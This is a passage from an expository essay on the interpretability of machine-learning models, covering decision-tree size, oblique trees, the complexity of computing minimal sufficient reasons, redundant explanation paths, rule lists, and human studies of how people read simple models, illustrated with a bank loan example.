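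### Trees that can fit any dataset

Räz also argues against calling trees intrinsically interpretable. If nothing stops an algorithm from splitting, it can continue until every past loan has its own leaf. The tree then gives the correct output for every loan in the data, unless two borrowers have identical records but different outcomes. With 1,000 loans, it may need as many as 1,000 leaves, making it little more than a list of the loans arranged for quick searching.

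A tree of unlimited size can match an arbitrarily complicated function at every point in a finite dataset. Räz thinks that such functions aren't interpretable, and that a tree that can reproduce one isn't either. He concludes that only small trees are interpretable.

He contrasts them with linear models, which he says overfit less, meaning they match fewer chance events in the training data. The original linear loan model has three adjustable numbers, far too few to match 1,000 arbitrary outcomes. But if the bank has 1,000 inputs, and no input is a weighted sum of the others across its 1,000 past loans, a linear model has enough weights to match every outcome exactly. His contrast therefore depends on the linear model having few inputs.

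Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree, with a tree becoming less interpretable as it grows. He therefore doesn't have to identify a split at which people stop understanding the tree, as he would if he thought that a tree either is or isn't interpretable.

### A diagonal boundary

The size of a tree also depends on which tests it can use. For example, an ordinary tree has to use a staircase to approximate the earlier policy of refusing anyone who owes more than they earn. Let x be income and y be debt, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose applicants are spread evenly over the resulting square. The policy refuses everyone above the diagonal line y = x.

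One way to build the staircase is to cut the square into k columns of equal width and give each column a cut-off for y, halfway between the heights where the diagonal enters and leaves the column. Each column needs two leaves, one for "refuse" and one for "grant", so the tree has 2k leaves.

The tree is wrong in two small triangles in each column, where the diagonal is below the cut-off on one side and above it on the other. The two shorter sides of each triangle have length 1/(2k), so its area is ½ × (1/(2k))² = 1/(8k²). There are 2k triangles, which gives a total error of

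2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

| Columns | Leaves | Applicants misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 5% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.1% |

Halving the error doubles the number of leaves, and no finite number of columns eliminates the error. But if the tree could test whether y is greater than x, it would make no mistakes with just one test and two leaves.

The tree with 50 leaves could satisfy Upadhya and Cohen's strict depth limit of six, since five tests are enough to find the right column out of 25 and a sixth compares y with the cut-off. Anyone could trace an applicant through the tree, but a reader who saw only its 50 rules might never realise that they approximate a comparison between debt and income. The policy is very simple, and the tree is large because its tests are badly suited to expressing it.

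A developer can avoid the staircase by allowing slanted tests, which compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a fixed number. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), tests on one input are easy to read but may require a deeper tree to capture complex relationships between inputs. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, by Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, compares the two kinds of test on several datasets. In one, the task was to tell stars from galaxies among 4,192 faint objects, each described by 14 measurements. The slanted trees averaged 13 leaves and were 95.0 per cent accurate. C4.5, a widely used method with single-input tests, produced trees with 78 leaves that were 93.3 per cent accurate. Two other single-input methods needed only about 30 leaves and were about 94 per cent accurate, so the comparison with C4.5 exaggerates the benefit of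 slanted tests. On a dataset of iris flowers, all the methods produced trees averaging between three and five leaves.

Murthy and colleagues note that a slanted tree can contain more information than a single-input tree with more leaves, because each of its tests is more complex. For example, a slanted tree with 13 leaves has 12 tests. If each one uses all 14 measurements, the tree contains 180 numbers (14 weights and a constant per test), while a single-input tree with 30 leaves has only 29 cut-offs. Upadhya and Cohen add that people can't easily visualise a slanted test on more than two inputs.

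Trees that branch on curves are a compromise, since their tests are slightly more complex but they can need fewer leaves. In *Literati* (2026), such a tree with 20 leaves matched the accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40 on one dataset, and one with 25 leaves matched an ordinary tree with 35 on another. Accuracy was measured on the training data, so these results don't show that the smaller trees predict new cases equally well.

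### Does the family still matter?

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to think that size is not all that matters, and that a tree can have an advantage over a neural network with the same number of parts. The paper compares families of models by how quickly the work of answering a question about a model grows with the model's size. One question is how few of an applicant's inputs would have to change to reverse the decision, when every input is a yes-or-no fact.

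A computer can use a decision tree to find the fewest answers that would have to change for a refused applicant to be accepted. It visits every leaf marked "grant", counts how many of the applicant's answers differ from those on the path to it, and takes the lowest count. A tree with 1,024 leaves needs at most 1,024 counts. In a linear model, the computer can change inputs one at a time, starting with the one that raises the score most, until the score is high enough. For neural networks the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Trying all combinations of 50 yes-or-no inputs would take more than a thousand trillion attempts.

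So as models grow, it remains easier to answer questions about trees and linear models than about neural networks, at least in this respect. Linear models don't keep this advantage for every question. A bank might ask how many of all possible applicants with a given set of facts would get a loan. This is easy to compute for a tree, but for linear models and neural networks it belongs to the same class of very hard problems. These results also concern how work grows across a family of models, so they don't rule out Lipton's case of a small network that is easier to follow than a huge tree. They measure a computer's work rather than a person's understanding, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability.

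A collection of readable models may itself be unreadable. *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator*, an online essay, describes a typical model with 100 trees and up to three tests on each path. One case may have to go through 300 tests, and the whole model may contain 700, so even the path for a single case is no longer short. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that explanations for such collections can be very hard to compute even if every member is small, and finds that they are easier to compute for a few deep trees than for many shallow ones.

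According to the essay, a model with many trees is hard to interpret more because of interactions between inputs than because of the number of trees. If each tree had only one test, a developer could add up the outputs of all the trees that test income and draw the total as one graph, then do the same for every other input. This would be an additive model, with one graph per input whether it had 100 trees or 10,000. Counting a model's parts therefore overstates how hard it is to interpret when the parts can be combined this way.

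### Choosing a model when interpretability is a matter of degree

The term "interpretable model" can still be useful even if every family contains unreadable models and there is no sharp boundary between readable and unreadable ones, since many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary. For example, a developer comparing two equally accurate trees with the same kinds of tests can see that the one with 10 leaves is easier to understand than the one with 500.

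Comparing models from different families is harder. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes a common measure, decision complexity, which counts the tests and leaves in a tree and the connections in a neural network. The loan tree scores 5, and a full tree of depth 10 scores 2,047. A neural network with ten inputs, ten intermediate units and one output scores 110. This fits Lipton's suggestion that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree. But the deep tree applies just ten tests to each applicant, while the network uses all 110 connections every time. The paper presents the measure as an attempt to capture one part of simulatability.

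Räz doubts that interpretability can be measured on a single scale, because it depends on at least four things: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregular the effect of each input is, and how the inputs interact. A model can be simple in one of these respects and complex in another. For example, a small tree can contain an interaction among four inputs, which would be difficult to plot in an additive model, and still be easy to read as four yes-or-no questions. Without a single scale, he sees little prospect of a principled threshold for counting a model as interpretable.

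A legal rule would need some threshold, though. Rudin proposes banning opaque models where an interpretable one performs equally well, so someone would have to decide which models count as interpretable. Lawmakers could choose a number, as they do with speed limits, and accept only trees with ten leaves or fewer. But developers could meet that limit with slanted tests on dozens of inputs, or by testing a "behavioural index" that hides the complexity in a single number. The rule would have to restrict the tests and inputs as well as the number of leaves.

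Lipton recommends that anyone who calls a model interpretable specify what they mean. A bank could claim, for instance, that a refused applicant can trace the decision in five minutes, or that an inspector can find out in a day how income affects every applicant. People can check claims like these, and a model may satisfy only one of them.

The model's family helps a developer predict which claims will still hold if the model has to grow. Developers often have a reason to let it grow. The 2025 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* reports that larger trees are generally more accurate than sparse ones, especially on complex tasks. If the bank mainly has to answer individual applicants, it can let a tree grow far beyond what an inspector could understand, provided that the path through the tree is the answer those applicants need. If it has to show how income affects everyone,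 a linear or additive model is the safer choice.

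## The view that even small models need explaining

Letting a decision tree grow makes sense only if the path through it is a good answer to an applicant who asks "why was I refused?" Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and several colleagues, computer scientists who apply formal logic to machine learning, argue that the path is often a poor answer, even in small trees, because it can include tests that made no difference to the output and most readers can't tell which ones. They accept that a person can follow the path, but they reject Rudin's claim that a readable model is its own explanation.

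### Three warning signs

Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least one of three warning signs, and its tree tests for them in turn:

- Does the applicant have an unpaid tax bill? If yes, refuse. If no, go on.
- Has the applicant been bankrupt? If yes, refuse. If no, go on.
- Did the applicant make a false statement on the form? If yes, refuse. If no, grant.

An applicant whose only warning sign is the false statement goes through all three tests, so the path is "no unpaid tax bill, no bankruptcy, false statement". But the false statement alone guarantees refusal, because an applicant who also had an unpaid tax bill or a bankruptcy would be refused at an earlier test. Including the first two answers in the explanation makes it look as if the bank held a clean tax record against the applicant.

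The bank could shorten this path by testing for false statements first, but then applicants whose only warning sign is tested last would have the long path. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that no order avoids the problem. Whichever of the m warning signs the tree tests first, a "yes" leads straight to refusal and a "no" leaves the same task with m − 1 signs. The tree therefore always has a path of m tests on which only the last answer matters, so with 20 signs, one path has 20 tests and a reason of size one. This holds for every learning algorithm, provided the tree it produces gives the right output for every possible applicant.

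### Minimal reasons and minimal changes

The single answer "false statement" is a minimal sufficient reason: a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and from which nothing can be dropped. In symbols, a set S of inputs is sufficient for the output f(v) of an applicant v if

for every possible applicant x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

and it is minimal if removing any input from S breaks the guarantee. Logicians also call it an abductive explanation.

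Its counterpart answers the question "why not a different output?" A minimal change is a set of inputs that could alter the output if they took other values while the rest stayed the same, and from which nothing can be dropped. It is also called a contrastive explanation. In the loan tree, which refuses anyone with two or more defaults and anyone who earns less than 1,200 euros a month, the two notions work out as follows:

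| Applicant | Output | Minimal reasons | Minimal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defaults, 1,100 euros | refuse | income | income |
| Three defaults, 2,000 euros | refuse | defaults | defaults |
| Three defaults, 1,100 euros | refuse | defaults; or income | defaults and income together |
| No defaults, 2,000 euros | grant | defaults and income together | defaults; or income |

Every minimal reason shares at least one input with every minimal change. If a reason and a change had no input in common, making the change would give a different output without altering the reason's values, so the reason would not guarantee the output. The minimal reasons are exactly the irreducible sets that contain at least one input from every minimal change, so a computer can work out the reasons from a complete list of the changes.

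The first row shows that even the loan tree has a redundant path. The applicant with 1,100 euros goes through the default test and then the income test, but would be refused at that income with any number of defaults. The same flaw occurs in any tree with two outputs that tests one input and then, on one branch, tests another. The two lower leaves must give different outputs, or the second test would be pointless, so one of them gives the same output as the upper leaf. On the path to that leaf, the first answer makes no difference. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a textbook example, a tree that classifies drawings as crosses or circles and has one redundant path out of three.

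Strictly, the definition fixes the applicant's income at exactly 1,100 euros, but it is more useful to know that any income below 1,200 leads to refusal. Izza and colleagues therefore state reasons in terms of the conditions on the path, and they leave out inputs that the path never tests. For the applicant with three defaults and an income of 1,100 euros, the tree stops at the default test, so income did not produce the refusal, although it would have been enough to guarantee one. Leaving income out fits the aim of explaining what happened. But an applicant deciding what to do next also needs to know about the income condition, because clearing the defaults alone will not secure the loan.

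### The tic-tac-toe tree

Marques-Silva and his colleagues often use a tree that predicts outcomes in tic-tac-toe. It comes from *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, the work by Hu, Rudin and Seltzer on finding the best small tree, so nobody can blame its flaws on a careless algorithm. Each input records whether player X holds a particular square: the centre (input 1), top left (2), bottom right (3), bottom left (4) or top right (5). The tree has eight leaves:

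| Answers along the path | Output | Inputs in the minimal reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 no, 2 no, 3 no | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 no, 2 no, 3 yes, 4 yes | 1 | 3, 4 |
| 1 no, 2 no, 3 yes, 4 no, 5 yes | 1 | 3, 5 |
| 1 no, 2 no, 3 yes, 4 no, 5 no | 0 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 1 no, 2 yes, 4 yes | 1 | 2, 4 |
| 1 no, 2 yes, 4 no, 5 yes | 1 | 2, 5 |
| 1 no, 2 yes, 4 no, 5 no | 0 | 1, 4, 5 |

Suppose X holds only the bottom-right and top-right corners among these squares. Written as zeros and ones, the input is (0,0,1,0,1). It follows the longest kind of path, which tests all five inputs and gives the output 1. But inputs 3 and 5 are enough. To check this, a reader can keep both at 1 and try every combination of the other three:

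| Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output never changes, so the reason is sufficient. It is also minimal, because the output becomes 0 if we change only input 3, giving (0,0,0,0,1), or only input 5, giving (0,0,1,0,0). With those two inputs fixed, the other three answers on the path can take any value without affecting the output.

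This reason can be found without trying every combination. The output changes only if the input reaches one of the three leaves marked 0. The input (0,0,1,0,1) conflicts with the path to the first leaf only on input 3, with the path to the second only on input 5, and with the path to the third on inputs 2 and 5. A sufficient reason must keep at least one conflict with each path, so it needs inputs 3 and 5. These two are enough, because input 5 also blocks the third path.

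Six of the eight paths contain at least one unnecessary answer. The algorithm that built the tree penalises errors and leaves, but not unnecessary answers on a path. Some trees have no unnecessary answers. In the resort example, beach staff miss winter payments and ski staff miss summer ones, so predicting any payment requires both job and season, and no path can be shortened. Izza and colleagues prove that a tree is free of redundancy only if every path is a minimal reason, and argue that few functions allow this.

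### Rule lists

In a tree, the path is at least a sufficient reason. In a rule list, the condition of the rule that gave the output may not be, because an earlier rule can override it. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* illustrates this with a list that uses six yes-or-no inputs:

- If 1 and 3 are yes, output 1.
- Otherwise, if 2, 4 and 6 are yes, output 0.
- Otherwise, if 1 is no and 3 is yes, output 1.
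- Otherwise, if 4 and 6 are yes, output 0.
- Otherwise, if 1 and 3 are no, output 1.
- Otherwise, if 6 is yes, output 0.
- Otherwise, output 1.

When inputs 2, 4 and 6 are yes and the others are no, the second rule applies and gives 0. But "2, 4 and 6 are yes" does not guarantee 0, because if 1 and 3 were also yes, the first rule would give 1. The reason must also include either that 1 is no or that 3 is no, since either one blocks the first rule.

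Adding input 1 gives a minimal reason with four inputs (1, 2, 4 and 6). Adding input 3 instead gives 2, 3, 4 and 6, which is sufficient but not minimal. When input 3 is no and inputs 4 and 6 are yes, the fourth rule gives 0 even if the second does not apply, so input 2 can be dropped, leaving a minimal reason with three inputs (3, 4 and 6). To find it, a reader has to look at rules below the one that gave the output as well as those above it. The example also shows that a minimal reason, from which nothing can be dropped, need not be the smallest one.

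*No silver bullet* (2023) proposes a simple recipe people can use to find a correct reason for a rule list's output. They take the conditions of the rule that applied and, for each earlier rule with a different output, add the first condition that the case fails. The recipe always gives a sufficient reason, but often a redundant one. The paper conjectures that any recipe simple enough to use by hand will give redundant reasons for some lists.

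Saying what would change the output can be even harder. The paper proves that deciding whether any change to the input would change a rule list's output is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is NP-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them, but nobody has found one.

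The proof turns a known NP-complete problem into a rule list. The problem is to satisfy many requirements at once, each of the form "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". In a simplified version of the proof, each requirement becomes a rule that outputs 0 when the requirement fails, such as "if A is false, B is false and C is true, output 0". The last line is "otherwise, output 1", so a case that gets 0 can be changed to get 1 only if some combination of inputs satisfies every requirement. Each rule has just three conditions and is easy to read, but a change that avoids one rule may trigger another.

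This result is less discouraging for an actual bank than it sounds. It concerns the worst cases as lists grow, and a person can easily see how to alter the output of a list with three or four rules. A bank also has records of past applicants, and if the list gives any of them a different output, then some change to the current applicant's inputs would alter the output. But the records may not show whether such a change exists for an applicant who can't change their age or past defaults, because the bank then needs a different output for someone who matches the applicant on those inputs. The records also don't show which of the differences between two applicants are needed to alter the output.

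### Redundancy in models built from data

To find out how common redundant paths are in practice, Izza and colleagues trained trees on a selection of 67 public datasets with two tools. One of them, Interpretable AI (IAI), is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to six tests per path. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in the IAI trees were redundant. The figure for the other tool, ITI, was 46.9 per cent. The averages hide large differences between datasets, as these IAI trees show:

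| Dataset | Paths | Redundant paths | Average share of inputs that can be dropped from a redundant path |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 22 | 86% | 45% |
| lending | 23 | 73% | 25% |
| adult | 42 | 33% | 25% |
| compas | 39 | 17% | 17% |
| letter | 64 | 1% | 20% |

The letter tree probably has so little redundancy because its possible outputs are the letters of the alphabet. A test is unnecessary only if other branches lead to the same output, which is less common when there are many outputs.

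The researchers also examined 24 trees printed in textbooks and papers, and every one had at least one redundant path. Trees from algorithms that search for the best small tree did no better: 55 to 75 per cent of their paths were redundant. One of these trees, built from the COMPAS data, had only five paths, three of them redundant.

In very deep trees, a path can be much longer than the minimal reasons for its output. One ITI tree had a path of 40 tests with minimal reasons of only five or six inputs. But ITI often tests the same input several times on one path, so not all of the other 34 or 35 tests involve inputs that a reader could ignore.

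*No silver bullet* measures redundancy per case instead of per path, and includes rule lists built with the CN2 algorithm. For some datasets, most cases had explanations with no unnecessary inputs. On the worst datasets, about 60 per cent of the inputs in the average explanation read off an IAI tree were unnecessary, as were about 50 per cent in the average one from a rule list. The paper also discusses a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, whose longest paths have 19 tests. On one of these paths, at least 10 of the 19 tests were redundant. The researchers found this by inspecting the tree by hand, because they could not get it in a form that their software could read. So an expert can find some of the redundancy without a computer, but a doctor or a patient might not be able to.

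### Which models are hardest to explain?

These results are part of wider research on how hard it is for a computer to explain different kinds of model. According to *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, this research judges whether a model is interpretable by whether a computer can find an explanation for it efficiently. Barceló and colleagues found trees and linear models more interpretable than neural networks, and they also have a theoretical result suggesting that shallow networks are easier to explain than deep ones. They found no clear order between trees and linear models, because it depends on what someone wants to know. Trees, for instance, have the advantage in counting tasks.

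The smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for a linear model than for a decision tree, at least when every input is a yes-or-no fact. Suppose an applicant's score is 10 points above the cut-off, and changing each of the model's five inputs could lower it by at most 2, 3, 4, 8 and 15 points respectively. The computer ignores the least important inputs first. Changing the first three could lower the score by 9 points in total, which wouldn't change the output, but changing the fourth as well could lower it by 17. The smallest reason therefore consists of the last two inputs. In a tree, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the computer can't rank them this way. It can find a single minimal reason quickly, but finding the smallest is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem in NP.

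More recent papers extend this analysis to other models that people consider simple. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* covers collections of small trees, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers additive models. The contributions in an additive model add up, as they do in a linear model, so the method for linear models also works for additive models if the computer can find the lowest point of each curve.

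Rule lists are harder to explain than single trees, although people usually put the two in the same category. Even finding one minimal reason is computationally hard for a rule list. A computer can rewrite any rule list as a tree, but the tree may be enormous. If a computer could always quickly find a tree of similar size, rule lists would be as easy to explain as trees. A short rule list can therefore be harder to analyse than a larger tree.

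### Does a redundant explanation do any harm?

A path with redundant conditions is still correct, because everything on it is true of the applicant and together the answers guarantee the output. Marques-Silva accepts this in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, but argues that redundancy is a problem because it draws attention to inputs that don't matter and people can keep only a few things in mind. Izza and colleagues worry that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms crucial for a diagnosis. Marques-Silva adds that anyone who tolerates redundancy would have to accept a list of all the inputs as an explanation.

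His last argument is weak, because redundancy comes in degrees. Even a redundant path leaves out the inputs it doesn't test, which may be most of what the bank knows about the applicant. In the adult tree, removing a quarter of the inputs from a redundant path of six tests would leave four or five, which is an improvement but hardly makes an unreadable explanation readable. The worry about misleading people is more convincing. In the example of the three warning signs, the path has only three answers and is short enough to read, but the applicant may wonder why the bank objects to a clean tax record.

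In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and his colleagues also set a demanding standard by calling a model comprehensible only if a person can find a sufficient and irreducible reason by inspecting it, without a computer. Few people who call trees readable have claimed that trees meet this standard. Rudin's main claim is that a readable model gives faithful explanations, and a path with an unnecessary test is faithful because the tree did carry out that test. A minimal reason, by contrast, depends only on which outputs go with which inputs. If the bank reversed the order of the tests in the loan tree, the path of the applicant with 1,100 euros would shrink to the income test, but the minimal reason would stay the same. The path therefore describes how the model reached the output, while the minimal reason describes what was enough to guarantee it.

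A minimal reason is not necessarily a good explanation either. In one tree that Izza and colleagues tested, a single path of ten tests had 39 minimal reasons, each with between two and four inputs. Someone has to choose among them, and logic does not determine which is the most helpful. Minimal reasons can also be long. If an applicant gets a loan because they have none of 20 warning signs, the reason has to include all 20 answers. *Logic-Based Explainability* acknowledges that some minimal reasons are too large for people to understand, and describes shorter reasons that make the output very likely but don't guarantee it.

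The claim that most people could not find the two-input reason in the tic-tac-toe tree is plausible, but *No silver bullet* offers no evidence from human readers. Its experiments measure only how much a computer can remove from an explanation.

Another objection is that the definition of sufficiency covers every combination of inputs, including ones that never occur. Suppose the bank uses the linear loan model, with a score of 20 + 0.05 × income − 30 × defaults and a cut-off of 80. An applicant with 4,000 euros a month and no defaults scores 220. If the credit register records at most four defaults, the score at this income can't fall below 100, so income alone is a sufficient reason for the loan. If the register allows for a fifth default, the score could fall to 70, so the reason must also include defaults. The minimal reason for the same model and applicant therefore depends on which inputs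 the bank treats as possible.

However, this objection doesn't help defend paths as explanations. Excluding impossible combinations leaves fewer cases for a reason to cover, so a reason that was sufficient before is still sufficient, and a shorter one may now be enough. Every redundant path stays redundant, and others may become redundant. The objection is a bigger problem for minimal changes, since a change that requires an impossible applicant is useless. *Logic-Based Explainability* describes work that infers constraints on which combinations are possible from data and takes them into account. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies how hard it is to compute explanations when only inputs like those in the data count.

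### Explaining small models by computer

In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and his colleagues say there are still important reasons for organisations to use small models, one of which is that computers can explain them efficiently. To explain a tree's output, the computer starts with all the inputs on the path and tries to drop them one at a time. It lets the dropped input take any value and checks whether the tree can now reach a leaf with a different output. If so, it puts the input back.

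For the applicant with 1,100 euros, the procedure first drops defaults from the reason. Every leaf the applicant could then reach is still marked "refuse", so it leaves defaults out. When it drops income, the applicant could reach the leaf marked "grant", so it puts income back. For the IAI trees, removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds to train one. Rule lists are hard to explain in theory, but in the experiments the software needed only a small fraction of a second per case.

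The calculation is a form of post hoc explanation because it happens after the model has produced its output. But it derives the reason logically from the tree itself, not from a second model that imitates the tree, so it avoids Rudin's objection that an imitation must be wrong somewhere. Getting the same guarantee for a neural network is much harder. In 2024, *Logic-Based Explainability* still described medium-sized and large networks as a challenge, though it reported progress with reasons that hold only for inputs within a set distance of the case being explained.

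A bank could therefore give the refused applicant both the tree and a computed reason. The applicant would not have to trust the software, because checking a reason is much easier than finding one. In the tic-tac-toe tree, checking that inputs 3 and 5 are sufficient means confirming that input 3 or input 5 blocks the path to each of three leaves marked 0.

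## What experiments show about people reading simple models

Only experiments with people can show whether the refused applicant would understand the loan tree or a computed reason. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) observe in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* that researchers who propose interpretable models often skip such experiments and just point out that their results look sensible. Four projects published between 2018 and 2022 did test readers, about 6,000 in total, all recruited through websites that pay people for short online tasks. Their findings seem to conflict, partly because the projects measured different things.

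### Four outcomes

Suppose a loan officer works with the loan tree, where the income cut-off is 1,200 euros a month. Someone who says that the officer understands the tree could mean any of these things:

- The officer can predict the output, for example that an applicant with 1,500 euros a month and no defaults will get a loan.
- The officer feels that the tree is clear.
- The officer catches errors, for example when the tree refuses someone with 1,100 euros a month who starts a much better-paid job next week.
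- The officer makes better decisions with the tree than without it.

An officer can predict every output and still miss the error about the new job, because following the model's tests doesn't require asking whether they make sense. Narayanan and colleagues call a task intrinsic if the reader needs only the model to do it, such as predicting the model's output. Catching errors is extrinsic because it also requires knowledge of the world. They say extrinsic tasks are what people ultimately care about, but these are harder to test fairly because participants know different things. Much of the evidence is therefore about prediction.

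### Predicting the output

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues gave each of 1,000 participants a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. For each model, participants worked out the yes-or-no output for one set of inputs, then said what the output would be after a small change to one input. The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed an addition test and confirmed that they had really tried. Someone guessing would get each question right about 50 per cent of the time, and both right about 25 per cent of the time.

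| Model | First input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The results support the common opinion that trees and logistic regression are easier to follow than neural networks. Answers to the second question about the network were not reliably better than guessing. But more than a third of participants got at least one of the two tree questions wrong, although these only required following a path through a diagram.

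The comparison between trees and logistic regression is less clear, because participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as arithmetic worksheets. The logistic regression worksheet had up to five multiplications with decimal weights and ended with a formula that people could paste into a search engine. On the first question, people did about equally well with logistic regression and the network, perhaps because the worksheets looked so similar. The second question should have been easy with logistic regression because, as Räz points out, a change in an input has the same effect everywhere in a linear model. Participants could see their earlier total and needed only one multiplication to update it. Only 62 per cent answered correctly, so many people either missed this shortcut or started from a wrong total.

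Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each output. In their example tree, a path of five tests took 17 operations and a path of ten took 32. Participants needed more time as the count rose for every type of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The researchers suggest that the other two types may have covered too narrow a range of counts to show a trend. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and some spent more than half an hour on one. People might struggle beyond about 100 operations, but no participant saw a tree or logistic regression of that size, so the difficulty could also be specific to networks.

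At least for trees, this supports the view that models become too hard for people to read as they grow. This applies even to following a single path, the task that growth should affect least.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked which kinds of complexity cause people the most trouble. They recruited 900 people for six experiments using decision sets, which are unordered if-then rules, none of which overrides another. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Depending on the question, participants had to work out what the rules recommended, judge whether a given recommendation was right, or decide whether changing one symptom or circumstance would change whether a recommendation was right.

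The researchers estimated how many seconds each addition to the rules cost people who answered correctly:

| Addition to the rules | Medical rules | Food rules |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of a relevant term | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A new concept is a combination of inputs that the rules treat as a unit. A bank's rules might call applicants "stretched" if they have high rent or large debts, and then refuse anyone who is stretched and has a recent default. Going from one new concept to five slows readers by an estimated 24 seconds or so, while going from two lines to ten slows them by only about eight or nine. The effect of repeated terms was too small to distinguish from chance. Lage and colleagues write that size had a statistically significant effect only for the food rules, but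 the figures in their table suggest that it had one only for the medical rules.

The researchers expected names like "stretched" to save time, but people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination instead. The researchers suggest testing whether names help more when people already know them or when the rules use them more often. Still, developers who shorten a model by inventing new terms may make it slower to read.

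None of these kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy, but people were less accurate when they had to say whether a change would matter than when they had to work out a recommendation. This difference gives some support to Marques-Silva and his colleagues' argument that reading a model's output is easier than seeing what the output depends on.

Lage and colleagues may have found no effect on accuracy because of how they ran the experiments. They told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty would mostly have slowed them down. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruits. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly good at handling rules, and many bank customers would probably have been excluded.

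### Does the size of a tree predict how well people understand it?

Most algorithms that build readable trees try to keep them small. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, consider size too crude a measure of how well people understand a tree, and they designed a survey to find a better one. Its trees classify animals as mammals, birds, fish and so on, using facts that most people know, such as whether the animal has feathers. Respondents have to:

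- classify an animal
- say which of its features would have to change for it to fall into another class
- check a general statement against the tree
- find a feature that is unusual for a class
- rate how hard the tree is to understand
- compare two drawings of the same tree.

The survey varies the number of leaves separately from the length of the branch that a question requires. This matters for the loan tree's larger relatives. A tree with 1,000 leaves might be hard to use because the reader has to find the right branch on a crowded page, or because the branch itself is long. The 2014 paper mentions only a preliminary analysis of ten respondents, which cannot settle the question. The group published a fuller study in 2016, under the title *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*

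Piltaver and colleagues also describe an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues (2011) that tested how well inexperienced users could use trees, rules and decision tables. With larger models of each kind, people were less accurate, slower and less confident. They did best with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and their outputs, like the earlier table of the loan tree's three regions. Layout can therefore make the same content easier or harder to use. Huysmans and colleagues also found that answering logical questions about a model was considerably harder than classifying a new case, which is consistent with the results of Lage and colleagues.

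### Two studies in public policy

The most direct challenge to the usual division between readable and opaque models comes from Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Just Not That Simple*. They tested whether people who might work with a model understand models called interpretable any better than black boxes. Their two studies each had 168 participants:

| | Education | Housing |
|---|---|---|
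| Participants | people working in education | people working in real estate |
| Data | 1,044 records of Portuguese students | 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington |
| Model's question | Will the student fail the final year? | Will the house sell for at least 645,000 dollars? |
| Purpose | extra tutoring for up to a quarter of students | tax inspections of up to a quarter of houses |

Each participant saw one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. The interpretable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear model, shown as a formula. The black box was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Half of its presentations included diagrams from SHAP, a post hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed to one output. For every model, participants also saw how important each input was to the model overall.

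Bell and colleagues measured understanding in four ways. Participants predicted the output for one student or house, then picked the input that was most important in the model overall. Finally, they answered five questions about how well they understood the system and three about how confusing it was.

When the researchers grouped the models into interpretable and black-box, they found no statistically significant difference on either task. The studies could easily have missed a moderate difference, though, because each participant answered only one question per task for each model. The grouping also hid some large differences between individual models. In the housing study, people predicted the output best with the random forest and SHAP together, but did significantly worse with the random forest alone than with the tree. In the education study, people did best with the random forest alone.

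The choice of the most important input also varied a lot between presentations:

| Presentation | Education: chose first-year grade | Housing: chose house grade |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 | 20 of 76 |
| Linear model | 72 of 77 | 71 of 84 |
| Random forest alone | 60 of 69 | 45 of 72 |
| Random forest with SHAP | 87 of 91 | 75 of 88 |

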